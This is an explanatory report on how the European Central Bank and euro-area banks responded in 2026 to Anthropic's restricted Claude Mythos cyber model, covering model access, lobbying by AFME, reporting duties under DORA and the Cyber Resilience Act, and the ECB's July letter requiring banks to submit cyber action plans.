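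Some of the article's other claims are more plausible. It reported that the ECB would raise the subject in its regular discussions with individual banks, and Elderson later promised much the same. It also reported that supervisors would hold banks accountable for their contractors' security. DORA already did so, so this would not have been a new demand. But the article's suggestion that banks should patch critical systems within days or hours seems to be its own interpretation, since it also said that the ECB had not published a list of specific technical measures.

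### Who attended, and who spoke?

Elderson's phrase "all banks under our supervision" presumably refers to the 111 significant institutions. It suggests that the ECB invited all of them, but it is weaker evidence that all of them attended. The ECB has not said whether the meeting was in person or online, or whom the banks sent. FStech's headline referred to "bank leaders", but the article itself mentioned only "major lenders", and banks may have sent their heads of IT or security instead of their chief executives. Who attended affects how much the meeting could achieve, because a security chief would have understood the presentation best but a chief executive could have secured funding afterwards.

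According to de Guindos, at least one US bank spoke at the meeting, but he did not name it in the remarks that Reuters published. JPMorgan Chase is an obvious candidate because it had access to Mythos and has a subsidiary under ECB supervision, but other US banks had access too. It is unclear whether the speaker worked for the bank's euro-area unit or came from its headquarters, where people were more likely to have used the model.

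There is no sign that Anthropic took part, and none of the published accounts of the meeting mentions a speaker from the company. The Financial Times reported before the meeting that Anthropic had agreed to give high-level briefings to some organisations outside the US. The newspaper named the European Commission and the Financial Stability Board, which brings together finance ministries and central banks from the G20 countries, but not the ECB.

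The press outside the English-speaking world does not supply the missing details. In Italy, Il Sole 24 Ore's *ECB convenes European banks to tackle cyber threat by Claude Mythos* relied on the Financial Times for its account of the plan. The French site ActuIA reported that the ECB had summoned banks that week, and focused on their lack of access to the model. No participant seems to have described the meeting in the German, French, Italian or Spanish press.

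As a result, the banks' own assessments of the threat, which Elderson had mentioned first, are the least-known part of the meeting. AFME's letter gives some idea of what large banks wanted from the ECB at the time, but it is a lobby group's position, not a record of the meeting.

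## What could euro-area banks do without access to Mythos?

Without Mythos, euro-area banks could still do most of what the ECB asked for in May. They could install patches faster, scan their own programs with AI models already on the market, and fix weaknesses that inspectors had found years earlier. But they could not search their software with the best tool available, which several US banks were using. Access widened later in 2026, though it is unclear how many euro-area banks have benefited.

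### Who had the model in May

Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public in April because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to stop attackers from misusing the model. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and mentions more than 40 other, unnamed organisations. Members were to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source software, and to share what they learned as far as they could. Once Anthropic's free credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $125 per million tokens of output. According to Reuters, this was five times the price of Anthropic's best widely available model.

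JPMorgan Chase was the only bank on the public list, but Reuters reported on 13 May that Goldman Sachs, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley had access too. Anthropic said it chose the unnamed organisations because they build or maintain critical software, a description that doesn't obviously fit a bank. Political support may have helped the banks get access, as Trump administration officials were encouraging banks to look for vulnerabilities with the model, according to The Star's *Wall Street banks try out Anthropic's Mythos as US urges testing* (2026).

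On 13 May, Elderson said that euro-area banks had no access to Mythos and that only organisations in the United States did. The claim about the United States was not quite right, because the UK's AISI had tested the model. His claim about euro-area banks is harder to check because Anthropic had not named most members. But the ECB had been asking its banks for weeks how prepared they were, and would probably have known if one of them had the model.

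Banks outside the US had expected to get Mythos sooner. On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that UK financial institutions would have it "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). Five days later, Reuters' *Anthropic plans to provide Mythos access to European banks soon, sources say* (2026) attributed the plan for European banks to three people familiar with the matter. Both plans slipped, and in mid-July Seers, in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*, was still reporting that UK banks could not use the model.

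European bankers and officials disagreed about how much this mattered. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted "all relevant institutions" to have access so that the technology would not distort competition, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026). Christian Sewing, chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said everyone was trying to get access but it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. By the time of the ECB's meeting, The Next Web was objecting that banks had to defend themselves against "threats they cannot fully see".

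### "Not an excuse for inaction"

Elderson had already answered that complaint in his interview of 13 May. He said lack of access "is not an excuse for inaction" and made it even more important for banks to act at once. The strength of this answer depends on whose software contains the flaw.

| Where the flaw is | What a bank without Mythos could do | What it still lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Software made by a Glasswing member | Install the member's patches quickly | Warning before the patch came out |
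| Open-source software | Install patches, and scan the code with other AI models | Any flaws that only Mythos would find |
| Software from other suppliers | Press the supplier to search for flaws, and isolate the system | Usually the source code, and any power to repair it |
| The bank's own programs | Scan the code with other AI models and hire human testers | A search by Mythos, which no one else could do for it |

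Banks could leave flaws in other companies' software to the makers, who were finding and fixing them. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and had patched them all by 21 April, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, disclosed 26 vulnerabilities on 13 May, compared with its usual fewer than five a month. Any customer could install these patches, but a bank now had several times as many to test and install.

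Elderson's answer is most convincing for the faults the ECB had been finding since at least 2020. A bank does not need advanced AI to test its back-ups or divide up its network, and both measures limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

The bank's own programs are the difficult case. Some of the existing AI tools that Elderson recommended for it were good. Anthropic sold Claude Security, which scans a company's code and suggests patches. By early June it was running on publicly available models such as Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The security firm Aisle tested small, cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. American Banker's *Experts throw cold water on Anthropic's new AI model* reported that they "recovered much of the same analysis". A bank can run such a model on its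 own computers, without sending its source code to another company. However, Aisle knew in advance which flaws to test. A bank with millions of lines of its own code doesn't know where to look, so Aisle's result is weak evidence of how many flaws a small model would find there.

Other tools were probably a poorer substitute for Mythos's ability to combine minor flaws, which could show a bank what to repair first. But some of the ECB's 111 banks might have gained little from access. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike, a Glasswing member, told Reuters that his team spent a weekend working out how to use the model before it started looking for bugs. Reuters' sources said that smaller banks lacked the money and computing power to use it. Anthropic wrote in June that the bottleneck was now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, and banks could speed up their own patching without Mythos.

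ActuIA made the complaint in legal terms, arguing that DORA requires banks to manage their IT risks but gives them no right to the tool that would help them do it. This is true, but DORA doesn't require banks to use any particular tool either. ActuIA also wrote that the ECB was asking banks to make Mythos part of their defences, but Elderson had asked them to use the tools they could already get.

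Banks could use public advice, such as CERT-EU's, to set priorities, but it could not identify the flaws in their own systems. On 15 May the UK authorities published a statement on frontier AI. According to American Banker's summary, it covered governance, finding vulnerabilities, outside suppliers, protection and recovery, and created no new rules.

### What US banks could pass on

Until mid-May, Glasswing members had to keep their findings confidential under agreements they had signed. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, members had asked for confidentiality, partly because they feared that attackers would target them. In the week of 11 May, Anthropic began telling members that they could generally share findings, tools and code as they saw fit, including with other companies' security teams, regulators,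 industry bodies and the media.

Members still had to follow the norms of responsible disclosure, under which whoever finds a flaw usually tells the software's maker first and keeps the details from others until a patch is ready. A US bank could describe a flaw in detail only once the patch existed, when other banks needed the information least. Before then it could suggest precautions, such as taking a certain kind of system off the internet, without saying why. Knowing about a flaw in the US bank's own programs would be of little use to another bank, except as a hint about where to look.

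The EU's DORA regulation allows banks to share information about cyber threats within trusted groups, but does not require them to share any with competitors. Banks that do share must protect confidential business information and personal data and follow competition rules.

Large US banks shared information with smaller US banks. Reuters reported on 13 May that the large banks were passing on data about their findings so that others could prepare. American Banker wrote that the new terms let JPMorgan formally share vulnerabilities with community and regional banks "for the first time", so the earlier help was probably informal or fairly general.

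There is much less evidence for euro-area banks. The only confirmed case is a US bank's presentation at the ECB's meeting, and nobody has published its contents. Banks may have exchanged more in private, for example through FS-ISAC, an industry body for sharing information about cyber threats. FS-ISAC's *Sector Risk Advisory* urged financial firms to develop and test fixes with other institutions and suppliers before a vulnerability became public. Such exchanges are confidential, so they could have taken place without leaving any public evidence.

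A bank's suppliers may have been a better source of information than its competitors. An adviser quoted in American Banker's *'Knock on wood'* suggested that banks outside Glasswing get their cloud, security and infrastructure suppliers to send them early alerts as well as patches. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were all members of Glasswing. The ECB worries about banks' dependence on a few cloud companies, but that dependence could help here because one supplier with Mythos could warn many banks at once.

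UK banks also lacked access to Mythos. In July the Bank of England set up a permanent forum in which the most important UK banks share their experience of using frontier AI for cyber defence, according to the Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*. The UK's financial regulator, finance ministry and cyber security agency also take part.

### How access changed after the meeting

European politicians had been pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos for weeks. Euro-area finance ministers demanded it, and on 4 May the EU's economy commissioner, Valdis Dombrovskis, confirmed that the European Commission was in talks with the company. The Commission wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with the model, according to Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow*. By mid-May, Spanish officials were describing the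 talks as stuck. OpenAI, meanwhile, was discussing access to its own cyber-capable model with the Commission, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

Access to Mythos widened soon after the ECB's meeting, although there is no sign that the meeting was the reason. Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May to ask for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, could join Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. On 2 June Anthropic announced about 150 new Glasswing members in more than 15 countries.

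No euro-area bank is publicly known to have been among the new members of Project Glasswing, but Anthropic declined to name them, according to Tolomia (2026) in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*. Japanese banks reportedly did gain access, as CX Today noted in *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*.

Euroclear, a Belgian company that settles securities trades, confirmed that it would get access to Mythos, and the newspaper De Tijd reported that SWIFT, the network through which banks send each other payment instructions, would too (Nieuws.nl, *Euroclear krijgt toegang tot AI-model Mythos van Anthropic*, 2026). Euro-area banks rely on both, and a serious flaw at either could disrupt many banks at once. Fixing such flaws might therefore protect the banking system more than giving the model to one more bank.

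In June Anthropic also released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing members, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards*. Euro-area banks could briefly use Fable 5, which was in the same class as Mythos but had safeguards against dangerous requests. On 12 June Anthropic disabled access to both models because of a US export-control order, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026) reported. The order required Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals on national security grounds. Constantin's *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (2026) reported that some early members, such as Cisco, kept access to the older Mythos Preview, but ENISA lost it.

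Anthropic got approval in late June to restore some access to Mythos 5, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026). Fable 5 returned on 1 July with more safeguards. Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that requests triggering its security controls now went to the weaker Opus 4.8. For a bank's security team, Fable 5 was therefore often no better than the model the team already had.

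In May, ActuIA had blamed the access gap on Anthropic's commercial choices. After the June order, that was at best a partial explanation. The order also showed the risk of relying on a single US model, since a bank that had built its patching around Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to the model.

This strengthened the case for a European alternative. BNP Paribas, the euro area's largest bank by assets, was one of several European institutions helping the French company Mistral AI develop a cyber security model, according to The Next Web's *BNP Paribas works with Mistral on a European answer to Anthropic's Mythos*. But in May the model was unfinished and had no confirmed release date, so it could not help with work the ECB wanted done immediately.

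ENISA received Mythos 5 in September, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency by then already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. In August, ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun to offer Mythos 5's cyber capabilities through other companies' security products.

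A more important change for banks came on 6 October, when Anthropic opened its newer Mythos models to security teams that pass a check. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.
- **Red Team Access** covers building exploits and authorised penetration testing. It requires more evidence, and reviews were taking longer than the two-week target. A bank that hires outside testers can't apply on their behalf, so the testing firm has to apply itself.
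- **Specialized Access** is for high-risk tests of critical systems, such as the infrastructure for transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this level.

Euro-area banks thus have a route to Mythos that they lacked in May, but Anthropic does not name the participants. Under the programme, Anthropic retains customers' data to watch for misuse unless they have an exemption, so banks may hesitate to send their source code.

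### How long could restricted access protect anyone?

Restricting Mythos also protected banks that did not have it, as long as attackers had no model as good. Open-weight models matter most here because attackers can run them privately and remove their safeguards. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best models in cyber security. With that lag, they would have caught up with Mythos Preview between early October and early November, counting from 7 April, when Anthropic announced it.

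Based on Epoch AI's estimate for open models in general, the banks had roughly four and a half to five and a half months left before open models matched Mythos Preview when the ECB met them on 26 May. Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date, so open models may have needed somewhat longer. Palo Alto Networks had warned of three to five months, according to The Next Web. On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months.

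Even so, the restriction could give banks a head start of months, not years, which would help only if they spent it on repairs. A bank that didn't start repairs until its action plan was due on 31 October would have used up most or all of that time on planning.

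## What did banks ask of the ECB, and what did they get?

Large banks mostly wanted more time. Their lobby group, AFME, asked the ECB to postpone inspections and tests so security specialists could focus on repairs, and to tolerate more interruptions to banking services in the meantime. The ECB gave banks five more months to complete a questionnaire and offered to consider other relief case by case. AFME also wanted changes to EU disclosure laws, which the ECB had no power to make.

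James Kemp, a managing director at AFME, set out the requests in a letter to Maria Julve, the ECB's head of non-financial risk. He dated it 26 May, the day of the ECB's meeting with banks, but did not mention that meeting. He was following up on a virtual roundtable held on 12 May. By his account, ECB staff had already offered there to consider short-term relief. The ECB does not seem to have published a reply, so the best evidence of its answer is Buch's letter of 7 July to banks' chief executives.

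| What AFME asked for | What is publicly known of the result |
|---|---|
| Delay on-site inspections | The ECB considers changes case by case |
| Delay threat-led penetration tests | No general delay |
| Cancel the IT Risk Questionnaire | The ECB moved the deadline from September 2026 to February 2027 |
| Accept more downtime for patching | The ECB told banks to review their own limits while keeping services stable |
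| Limit requests for data on vulnerabilities | No commitment |
| Give assurance about the ECB's own systems | No specific assurance |
| Press outside providers and other critical sectors | EU financial authorities are questioning major technology providers |
| Let firms patch before they disclose | No change to the law, and new reporting duties began on schedule |

### Inspections, tests and the questionnaire

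AFME mainly argued that inspections and tests take up the time of the same specialists who repair systems. In an on-site inspection, a team of supervisors visits one bank's offices to examine how it works, while a targeted review is a desk exercise that covers several banks (Starling Insights, *The Value of On-Site Supervision*, 2026). In August the ECB (2026) reported that inspectors typically spend 4 to 16 weeks on site. The process from kick-off to final report took an average of 29 weeks in 2026, down from 33 the year before.

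Threat-led penetration tests are demanding in a different way because the mock attack targets the bank's critical live systems, according to the EU's technical standards (reproduced by Springlex, 2025). The attack phase lasts at least 12 weeks, according to DORA TLPT, an unsigned website about the rules. Attackers and defenders then write reports and review the attack together.

Kemp wrote that delaying this work would free specialists immediately, "with limited impact to regulatory objectives". The claim of limited impact is doubtful, because inspectors found the incomplete inventories and untested back-ups. A bank can't patch servers missing from its inventory, however many specialists are free. In a letter to a member of the European Parliament on 25 June, the ECB (2026) listed both inspections and penetration tests among the tools that had supported its work on cyber risk. Walker reports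 that nearly three-quarters of lenders later received poor scores in the 2026 review, which also gave the ECB little reason to reduce its scrutiny.

AFME had a better case on timing. At the average pace, an inspection that began on the day of the meeting would have produced its final report in mid-December. By then, based on Epoch AI's estimate, attackers would probably have had open models as capable as Mythos Preview for weeks. A bank may learn of some problems during the inspection, but if it already has a long list of unrepaired faults, a new inspection adds little it can use quickly. But if nobody has inspected a bank's IT for years, an inspection could be worth far more than the staff time it takes.

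A general delay would have treated both kinds of bank alike. It would also have helped fewer banks than AFME's wording suggests, since the ECB began only 22 IT inspections in 2025. Buch instead left each bank to discuss changes to inspections and "deep dives" (detailed reviews of a single subject) with its JST. These discussions are private, so it is unclear how many banks have obtained a delay.

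Buch also said that banks may be able to postpone work on some old supervisory recommendations, which AFME had not specifically requested. This applies to recommendations that are outside the letter's main areas but take up a lot of IT risk staff's time. For example, a bank might put off improving a database for financial reporting, but it could not expect to delay work on a finding about patching, because Buch wanted banks to deal with open IT security findings without delay.

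She did not mention penetration tests, but she was only giving examples of activities the ECB might adjust, so a JST may have agreed to move a test. DORA normally requires the tests at least every three years. The ECB can ask a bank to test less or more often, but it has to base this on the bank's own risk profile and circumstances. The power therefore suits individual cases better than the general delay AFME wanted. Other authorities were not pushing for a pause either. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its formal warning of 25 June, *Systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), recommended more cooperation "alongside existing testing frameworks" and listed penetration tests among those frameworks.

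The tests are worth continuing because they show whether staff notice an intruder and how they respond, which a bank needs to know whichever flaw the intruder used. Frequent patching changes a bank's systems even during the testers' 12-week attack, so some of the flaws they use may be gone by the time they report.

The request about the IT Risk Questionnaire was the easiest to meet, because the questionnaire goes to every significant institution and the ECB sets the deadline itself. AFME asked the ECB to cancel the "June 2026" questionnaire, whereas Buch postponed an annual collection due in September 2026. These were probably the same exercise. June may have been when AFME expected banks to receive the questions or start work on them, but neither letter explains why the dates differ.

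Because of the postponement, the ECB has to judge banks' action plans without a new set of comparable answers from all of them. The relief for banks was also limited, because the same letter required each of them to submit an action plan by 31 October, only weeks after the questionnaire would have been due. The plan deals directly with AI-enabled attacks, so working on it is more likely to improve a bank's defences than answering the questionnaire.

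### Fast patches and stable services

Banks set limits on how long their services may be unavailable. AFME wanted supervisors to accept that firms might have to change these limits to patch quickly. Installing a patch can mean taking a system offline for a while, and a faulty patch can take it offline for much longer.

The number of patches matters as much as the speed. Suppose a bank installs 500 patches a year on its critical systems, and one fully tested patch in 500 causes an outage. The bank can expect one outage a year. If the number of patches triples, it can expect three, even though it tests as carefully as before. If it shortens its tests to keep up, and one patch in 100 then causes an outage, it can expect 15.

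The ESRB described the same choice in its warning. If too many critical flaws come to light at once, institutions may have to either stay exposed or risk outages by testing patches less. *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), an ESRB background paper, acknowledged that regulation is part of the problem. Financial firms must follow set procedures for testing and approving changes to their systems. These procedures keep the systems stable but can slow defensive measures.

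The CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which Elderson cited in Zurich, showed that one bad update can stop many firms at once. The comparison is imperfect, because the fault was in the supplier's update and not in any bank's decision to shorten its tests. If dozens of banks installed the same defective patch on the same evening, the disruption to payments could be much worse than if they had failed on different days. Banks can reduce this risk by installing a patch on a few machines first and waiting a few hours, though attackers can exploit the unpatched machines in the meantime.

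AFME was right that old limits on downtime can force a bank to leave flaws unpatched, but its request did not distinguish between planned and unplanned interruptions. A safer system justifies closing a payment service at three on a Sunday morning, with notice, but not an unexpected failure at noon on payday. A general tolerance for downtime would also excuse banks whose patches fail because their systems are old and poorly documented.

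Buch partly granted AFME's request. She told banks to review their tolerance limits, including those affected by more frequent patching, and suggested procedures that allow rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability". She gave no figure for acceptable extra downtime, so a bank's board has to choose the limit and defend it to the Joint Supervisory Team if services fail.

AFME had also asked the ECB to help "educate" JSTs about when to waive outdated expectations. It was presumably worried that a senior official might promise flexibility while the supervisors who deal with a bank every week kept applying the old expectations. It is not publicly known whether the ECB has given its JSTs such instructions.

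AFME wanted the ECB to tell firms directly about any change of approach, since public statements might undermine confidence in the financial system. But AFME published nearly all of the same requests in a position paper that month, and the ECB published Buch's letter, including the relief. Announcing a policy publicly makes it easier for outsiders to see whether supervisors are treating banks consistently.

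### Who should learn of a flaw before the patch?

AFME asked supervisors to limit their requests for data on banks' unrepaired vulnerabilities and to concentrate on aggregate figures, because a list of a bank's vulnerabilities would be very useful to an attacker. It also complained that some supervisors regularly ask firms to confirm that they know about particular vulnerabilities. If serious flaws become common, answering every such request will take time away from repairing them.

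Aggregate figures are safer to store, but they can hide the flaws a supervisor most needs to know about. A bank might report that its flaws stay open for ten days on average while one in its payment system has been open for a year. A supervisor could ask for the age and importance of the worst flaws and leave out the technical details, so that a thief who obtained the data would learn much less. Buch's letter did not promise to limit data requests, although an action plan need not list individual flaws.

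AFME went further with EU policymakers, arguing that firms must be able to patch a vulnerability before disclosing anything about it, even to a regulator or a computer security incident response team (CSIRT), the national body that handles cyber incidents. It also wanted to reverse what it described as a duty to notify all customers. It sought these changes to DORA and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), an EU law on the security of hardware and software products.

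The two laws have different triggers. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard sets out the deadlines:

| | DORA | CRA |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | A financial firm | The manufacturer of a product |
| What triggers a report | A major IT incident | Attackers actively exploiting a flaw, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| First report | Within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
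| Fuller report | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within one month | Within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or one month after the fuller report for a severe incident |

A bank falls under the CRA only for products it places on the market itself. An app that customers install on their phones might count, but suppliers are responsible for most of the software a bank buys.

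Reports under the CRA go through a single platform run by ENISA. AFME objected that a break-in there could give attackers details of flaws that many companies have not yet repaired. It also argued that exploitation does not always lead to disruption or stolen data, and that frequent public notices could erode confidence in banks.

But the CRA requires a manufacturer to report a flaw only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor is already exploiting it, as Addleshaw Goddard points out. By then at least one attacker knows about the flaw, so staying silent only keeps it from others. In the first report, the manufacturer only has to indicate that it is dealing with a reportable event and name the member states where the product is available.

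The law also gives sensitive reports some protection. Normally the first CSIRT passes a report on to CSIRTs in other affected countries, but in exceptional circumstances it may delay this, particularly if the manufacturer asks, according to the text of the law reproduced by Springlex (2024). The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for such delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page. The option to delay falls well short of AFME's request, because the first CSIRT still receives the report before there is a patch.

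The duty to inform customers is also narrower than AFME suggested. Manufacturers must tell affected users and, "where appropriate", all users, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Addleshaw Goddard calls this a risk-based duty, not a requirement for public disclosure. However, the Commission did not publish its final guidance on the law until July, after AFME had written its letter.

Waiting for a patch could leave customers and supervisors uninformed for months. The ESRB noted in its warning that software makers often get 90 days to fix a flaw before its discoverer makes it public. If criminals were already exploiting a flaw in a banking app, customers could lose money in that time without knowing that they should stop using the app. The supervisor could not warn other banks with the same software or tell whether failures at several banks had a common cause, which is a good reason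 to keep DORA's early reports in particular.

A compromise would be to report early but withhold the technical details until a patch exists. That would address most of AFME's security concerns, but not its worry that too many notices would alarm the public.

So far the law has not changed as AFME asked. Buch wrote in July that DORA's requirements remained "highly relevant and valid". The Commission's guidance of 27 July changed no obligations or dates, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's unofficial guide, *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) confirms that CRA reporting began on 11 September. Manufacturers that break the reporting rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

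The EU is considering a single entry point for reports under several laws, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. This would spare firms from using several channels but leave the deadlines and thresholds unchanged. The proposal was still going through the legislative process when Addleshaw Goddard wrote about the September deadline.

### The ECB's own systems, and everyone else's

Supervisors hold sensitive information about all the banks they oversee, so AFME asked for greater assurance that the ECB's own platforms were secure. The request was fair, since banks must hand over this information. In a footnote to his Zurich speech, Elderson said that supervisors had run cyber drills since 2023. In these drills, they practised detecting a large incident that might also affect their own systems, sharing information and coordinating their response. The drills prepare the ECB for a crisis, but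 banks cannot learn from them how well it protects their data from day to day.

AFME also wanted the ECB to put pressure on outside companies. It named the critical technology providers under EU oversight and the firms that run payment and settlement systems. For energy, telecommunications, water and transport, it suggested working through governments and those industries' regulators, since a bank supervisor has no authority over them.

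Other EU authorities have addressed part of this. The three European Supervisory Authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, oversee critical technology providers under DORA. In July they were asking major providers how they managed AI-enabled cyber risks, according to GRC Report's *European Financial Regulators Back ESRB Warning on Frontier AI Cyber Risks*. The ESRB called for better protection of payment and settlement systems. These steps were not necessarily responses to AFME, and banks are still responsible for the IT services they outsource.

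### Smaller banks

AFME made no separate request for smaller banks, although these banks have the most difficulty paying for better security. The ESRB explains that some costs are fixed, such as those of defensive software licences, staff and dealing with regulators. If a round-the-clock security team costs €3 million a year, it takes up 3% of a €100 million annual budget but 0.03% of a €10 billion one. Smaller banks may also struggle to attract specialists even when they have the money.

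Supervisors usually take such differences into account through *proportionality*, the principle that smaller and simpler banks should face lighter requirements. Elderson supported more proportionality in some areas and raised the option of lifting the €5 billion size limit for banks that can qualify for simpler rules. That would help few of the banks at the May meeting, most of which are far larger. He also insisted that proportionality "cannot come at a cost of prudent risk management" and that banks of every size needed sufficient operational resilience.

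He had good reason to be strict, because attackers do not go easier on small banks, and banks are connected through payments and shared suppliers. The ESRB warned that the weakest link could affect the stability of the whole system. However, a minimum standard does not help a small bank pay for the staff it needs to meet that standard. The ESRB suggested that financial institutions extend their existing joint initiatives to cover the use of frontier AI, which could spread some of the fixed costs.

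Buch's letter gave banks of all sizes the same relief. Postponing the questionnaire may have helped small banks most, because the same form takes up a larger share of a small IT department's time. But small banks had the same deadline for their action plans as the largest banks. Elderson had promised to help small banks by passing on good practices. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for a meeting with euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, the ECB was still assessing the action plans before sharing good practices from them.

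## What did the ECB's letter of 7 July require?

In the letter, Buch asked the chief executive of every significant institution to have the bank assess the threat from AI-enabled attacks and send its JST an action plan by 31 October 2026. Elderson had promised the letter in Zurich, a week after the meeting with banks, and it is the fullest written statement of what the ECB wanted. Buch specifically requested the plan but presented most of the technical measures as suggestions. DORA already obliged banks to do much of what those measures describe.

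### The assessment and the plan

Buch wanted banks to assess the threat "without delay", but she set a deadline only for the plan and did not ask to see the assessment. The plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and the dates. A promise to "improve patching" would not have been enough. An adequate entry might commit the bank to installing emergency patches on its remote-access systems at any hour from 1 February 2027, with four more engineers, and make the head of infrastructure responsible.

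Buch divided the work into urgent and longer-term measures. Banks had to start by patching faster, detecting intruders better and checking outside suppliers. They could take longer to replace old systems and improve recovery. Banks had almost four months to write the plan, but Buch expected "immediate and proactive measures", so they had no reason to delay repairs until it was ready.

The letter repeated much of what ECB officials had said in May and June, but it differed from Elderson's advice. He had said that banks must fix minor flaws right away, while Buch wrote of "risk-based remediation", starting with systems that outsiders can reach from the internet. Buch's approach is more workable for a bank with hundreds of minor flaws, but it gives less weight to the danger that a model will combine them.

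Elderson had also urged banks to use the AI tools they already had to look for flaws. Buch wrote only that such tools could complement other scanning "where appropriate", after a thorough assessment of their benefits and risks. A bank that takes six months to approve a new AI tool could be following her advice and still lose the time Elderson wanted it to spend looking for flaws.

### One flaw and the six focus areas

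In an annex, Buch listed six areas that each plan should cover. To see how they fit together, suppose a bank has twelve remote-access gateways, devices that employees and suppliers use to log in from outside. At 9 a.m., the manufacturer releases a patch for a flaw that lets anyone on the internet run commands on a gateway without a password. By 10 a.m., attackers have compared the old and new versions of the software and built a working exploit.

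Buch's first area is the *attack surface*, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get in. She wanted banks to identify their systems, including third-party software and open-source components, because the faulty code may also be in other products they use. If a subsidiary installed one of the bank's twelve gateways for a supplier years ago and nobody recorded it, the bank will patch eleven and think it is safe. She also wanted banks to expose as little as possible to the internet. If the bank had switched off four gateways that nobody needed, it would have only eight to patch. She suggested repairing systems at the edge of the network first, then cloud and internal ones, but reminded banks that attacks can also start inside, for example from an employee's infected laptop.

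The second area is patching at scale. The bank scans for the vulnerable version, tries the patch on one gateway and installs it on the others if employees can still log in. If every change needs the approval of a committee that meets on Thursdays, the bank loses two days. Buch suggested procedures for emergency changes and enough staff to handle more frequent patches. Contracts with IT providers should allow for the same speed. If an outside company runs the gateways and has five working days to install an urgent patch, the bank's emergency procedure won't get it installed sooner.

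Even if the bank patches every gateway by six in the evening, attackers have had eight hours to get in. The patch does not remove an intruder who entered at noon and created an administrator account. To find that intruder, the bank has to search its logs and network traffic for signs like new accounts or unusual transfers of data. This is the third area, monitoring and detection. It depends on the bank having already collected the right logs, and ECB inspectors had found that some banks failed to do so. Buch included "AI-enabled defensive capabilities" in the name of this area, but the one action she suggested under it does not mention AI.

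Someone also has to decide that Tuesday whether to cut off remote access until the patch is in place, which might stop hundreds of employees from working. The board can settle in advance who may make such decisions and how much disruption the bank will accept. The fourth area covers governance, funding, training and suppliers. Buch wrote that boards and senior managers should check whether they had enough money, staff and tools for faster patching. They should also review the bank's risk appetite framework, which sets limits on the risks it will take. One useful limit might be how long a critical flaw may stay unfixed on an internet-facing system.

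Buch also wanted banks to check how well their suppliers could cope with faster patching. Her call for training also covered customers and business partners, who might receive convincing fraudulent emails if an intruder had stolen their details. At the end of the annex, she suggested that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflected the risks. She did not explain why, but a company that attackers can shut down for weeks may be unable to repay a loan.

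If attackers had found the gateway flaw a month before the manufacturer did, the bank would have had no patch to install. Buch's fifth area, *defence in depth*, is based on the assumption that attackers will get past the outer defences. A bank can divide its network so that a gateway reaches only the few systems remote workers need. Under *zero trust*, systems keep checking every user, device and program, including those already inside the network. An intruder who controls a gateway would then need another way into the payment system.

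The fifth area also covers old equipment. If the manufacturer no longer supports three of the twelve gateways, the bank will probably never get a patch for them. Buch told banks to replace such systems, or to protect them with additional controls if they could not feasibly be replaced. This work is slow and expensive, which explains why she put it among the longer-term measures. But the unsupported gateways would be open to attack from the first morning, so the bank should shield them or take them offline long before it can replace them.

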